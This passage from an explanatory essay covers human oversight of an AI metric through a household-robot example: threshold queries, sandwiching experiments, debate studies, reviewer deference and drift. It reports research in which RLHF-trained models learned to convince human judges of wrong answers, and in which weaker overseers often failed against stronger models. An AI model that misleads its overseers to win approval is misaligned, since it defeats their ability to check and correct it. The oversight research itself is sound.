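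Suppose the robot has sorted 1,000 possible changes by their learned distances and needs to find the limit of what the owners will tolerate. It asks them about the change in the middle of the list, then about the middle of whichever half contains the limit, and so on. Ten answers are enough to find the limit, whereas ten questions about randomly chosen changes would typically leave between 100 and 200 changes undecided.

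But the shortcut relies on the list being in the right order. If the limit is near position 600 and the metric wrongly puts the loss of the letters at position 150, the robot asks about positions 500, 750, 625 and so on, and never about the letters. An owner who wonders whether the robot understands old papers would ask about them straight away. People also miss things, and few owners would think to ask about the pale patch of floor under the box.

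For present systems, it makes sense for the robot to choose the questions that set its threshold and for people to look for errors in the cases it does not mark as uncertain. The participants disagree about more advanced systems because they disagree about whether such a system could detect where its concepts differ from people's. If it could, most of its errors would be among its uncertain cases, as in the first row of the auditing table.

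### Cases that people cannot judge unaided

More checking doesn't help when the people doing it cannot tell what the right answer is. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) says it is virtually impossible for a human judge to compare defendants fairly across racial groups. It therefore ranks defendants only within each group and treats people at the same relative position in their groups as similar. Ranking within a group is easier, but the method assumes that defendants with equal ranks are equivalent, whatever their true risks.

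An AI assistant might instead help people answer the hard question. Suppose the robot proposes to discard a suitcase of papers in a language neither owner can read. An assistant could translate a few pages and point out names and dates, but the owners couldn't directly check whether it had left out something important.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment for such situations, called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than non-experts but less than experts, hence the name. The non-experts try to get good answers with the model's help but without the experts'. The researchers then score those answers against the experts' own.

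*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind. Participants chatted with an assistant that was often wrong while they answered exam questions from many subjects and questions about long passages they had too little time to read. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone and also beat people working without it, but stayed below expert level. So people can benefit somewhat from an unreliable assistant by questioning it.

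In a later paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave two models a text that human judges could not read in full, and had the models argue for opposing answers to a question about it. The judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges who had neither the text nor a debate.

Help from a model can also mislead people. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to win human approval. The models got better at convincing people but not at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often than before, by about 24 percentage points for questions about passages and 18 points for programming. A good oversight result on one task is also weak evidence about another. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models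 oversee stronger models in four games. When the stronger model had an advantage that would win it about 91% of ordinary contests, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games.

Sandwiching needs experts who know the right answers, and only the owners are experts on what they would mind. They can run a version of the experiment at home. A house-sitter who knows nothing about the family judges 50 of the robot's plans with the assistant's help, and the owners then judge the same plans themselves. Any disagreements help show the owners how reliable the assistant's help is. For example, the house-sitter might approve a plan to throw out the letters because the assistant called them "old correspondence".

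### Judges who drift or defer

People who check a metric every day may start accepting its results without really looking. Suppose a reviewer does this in 60% of cases and judges the rest perfectly. The 100 random checks will then find one error every 50 days instead of every 20. The metric will seem to have improved because the reviewer objects less often.

The simplest precaution is to collect the person's judgment before showing the metric's distance, but this isn't always possible. Shah's respondents had to see the two risk scores because the question was about the gap between them. But the instructions also said that the two defendants were similar by the community's standard and that an earlier phase had "already confirmed this". In fact, the pairs had been selected using a fitted metric, and respondents who thought the two defendants were very different had no way to object.

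The manufacturer can measure deference by slipping in plans with deliberately wrong verdicts. If a reviewer catches 8 out of 20, the checks are probably finding about 40% of the errors that pass through them, although with so few trials the true figure could be roughly 20% to 60%. Deference matters even more if the reviewers' answers go back into training, because a metric trained on the answers of people who defer to it learns partly from its own output, and its agreement score will rise whether or not it improves.

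Judges can also change their minds without any influence from the metric. Bechavod and colleagues' guarantee allows for this because it compares each round's decisions with the auditor's standard in that round. But it treats the latest standard as correct whether the auditor has reconsidered, grown tired or got used to the system.

To notice such changes, the owners can answer the same 50 questions every few months without looking at their old answers. If they normally give the same answer to 45 of them but this time match only 38, the drop is probably not due to chance, and they should go through the changed answers together. They may decide that the letters no longer matter, or find that living with the robot has gradually led them to expect emptier rooms.

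The robot's own comparison can drift in the same way. It measures each plan against the room as the owners last left it, so it may change the room by the full limit of 4.1 every day, and after a month the room could look nothing like the original. The owners should keep a dated set of photographs and, once a month, compare the room with the oldest ones.
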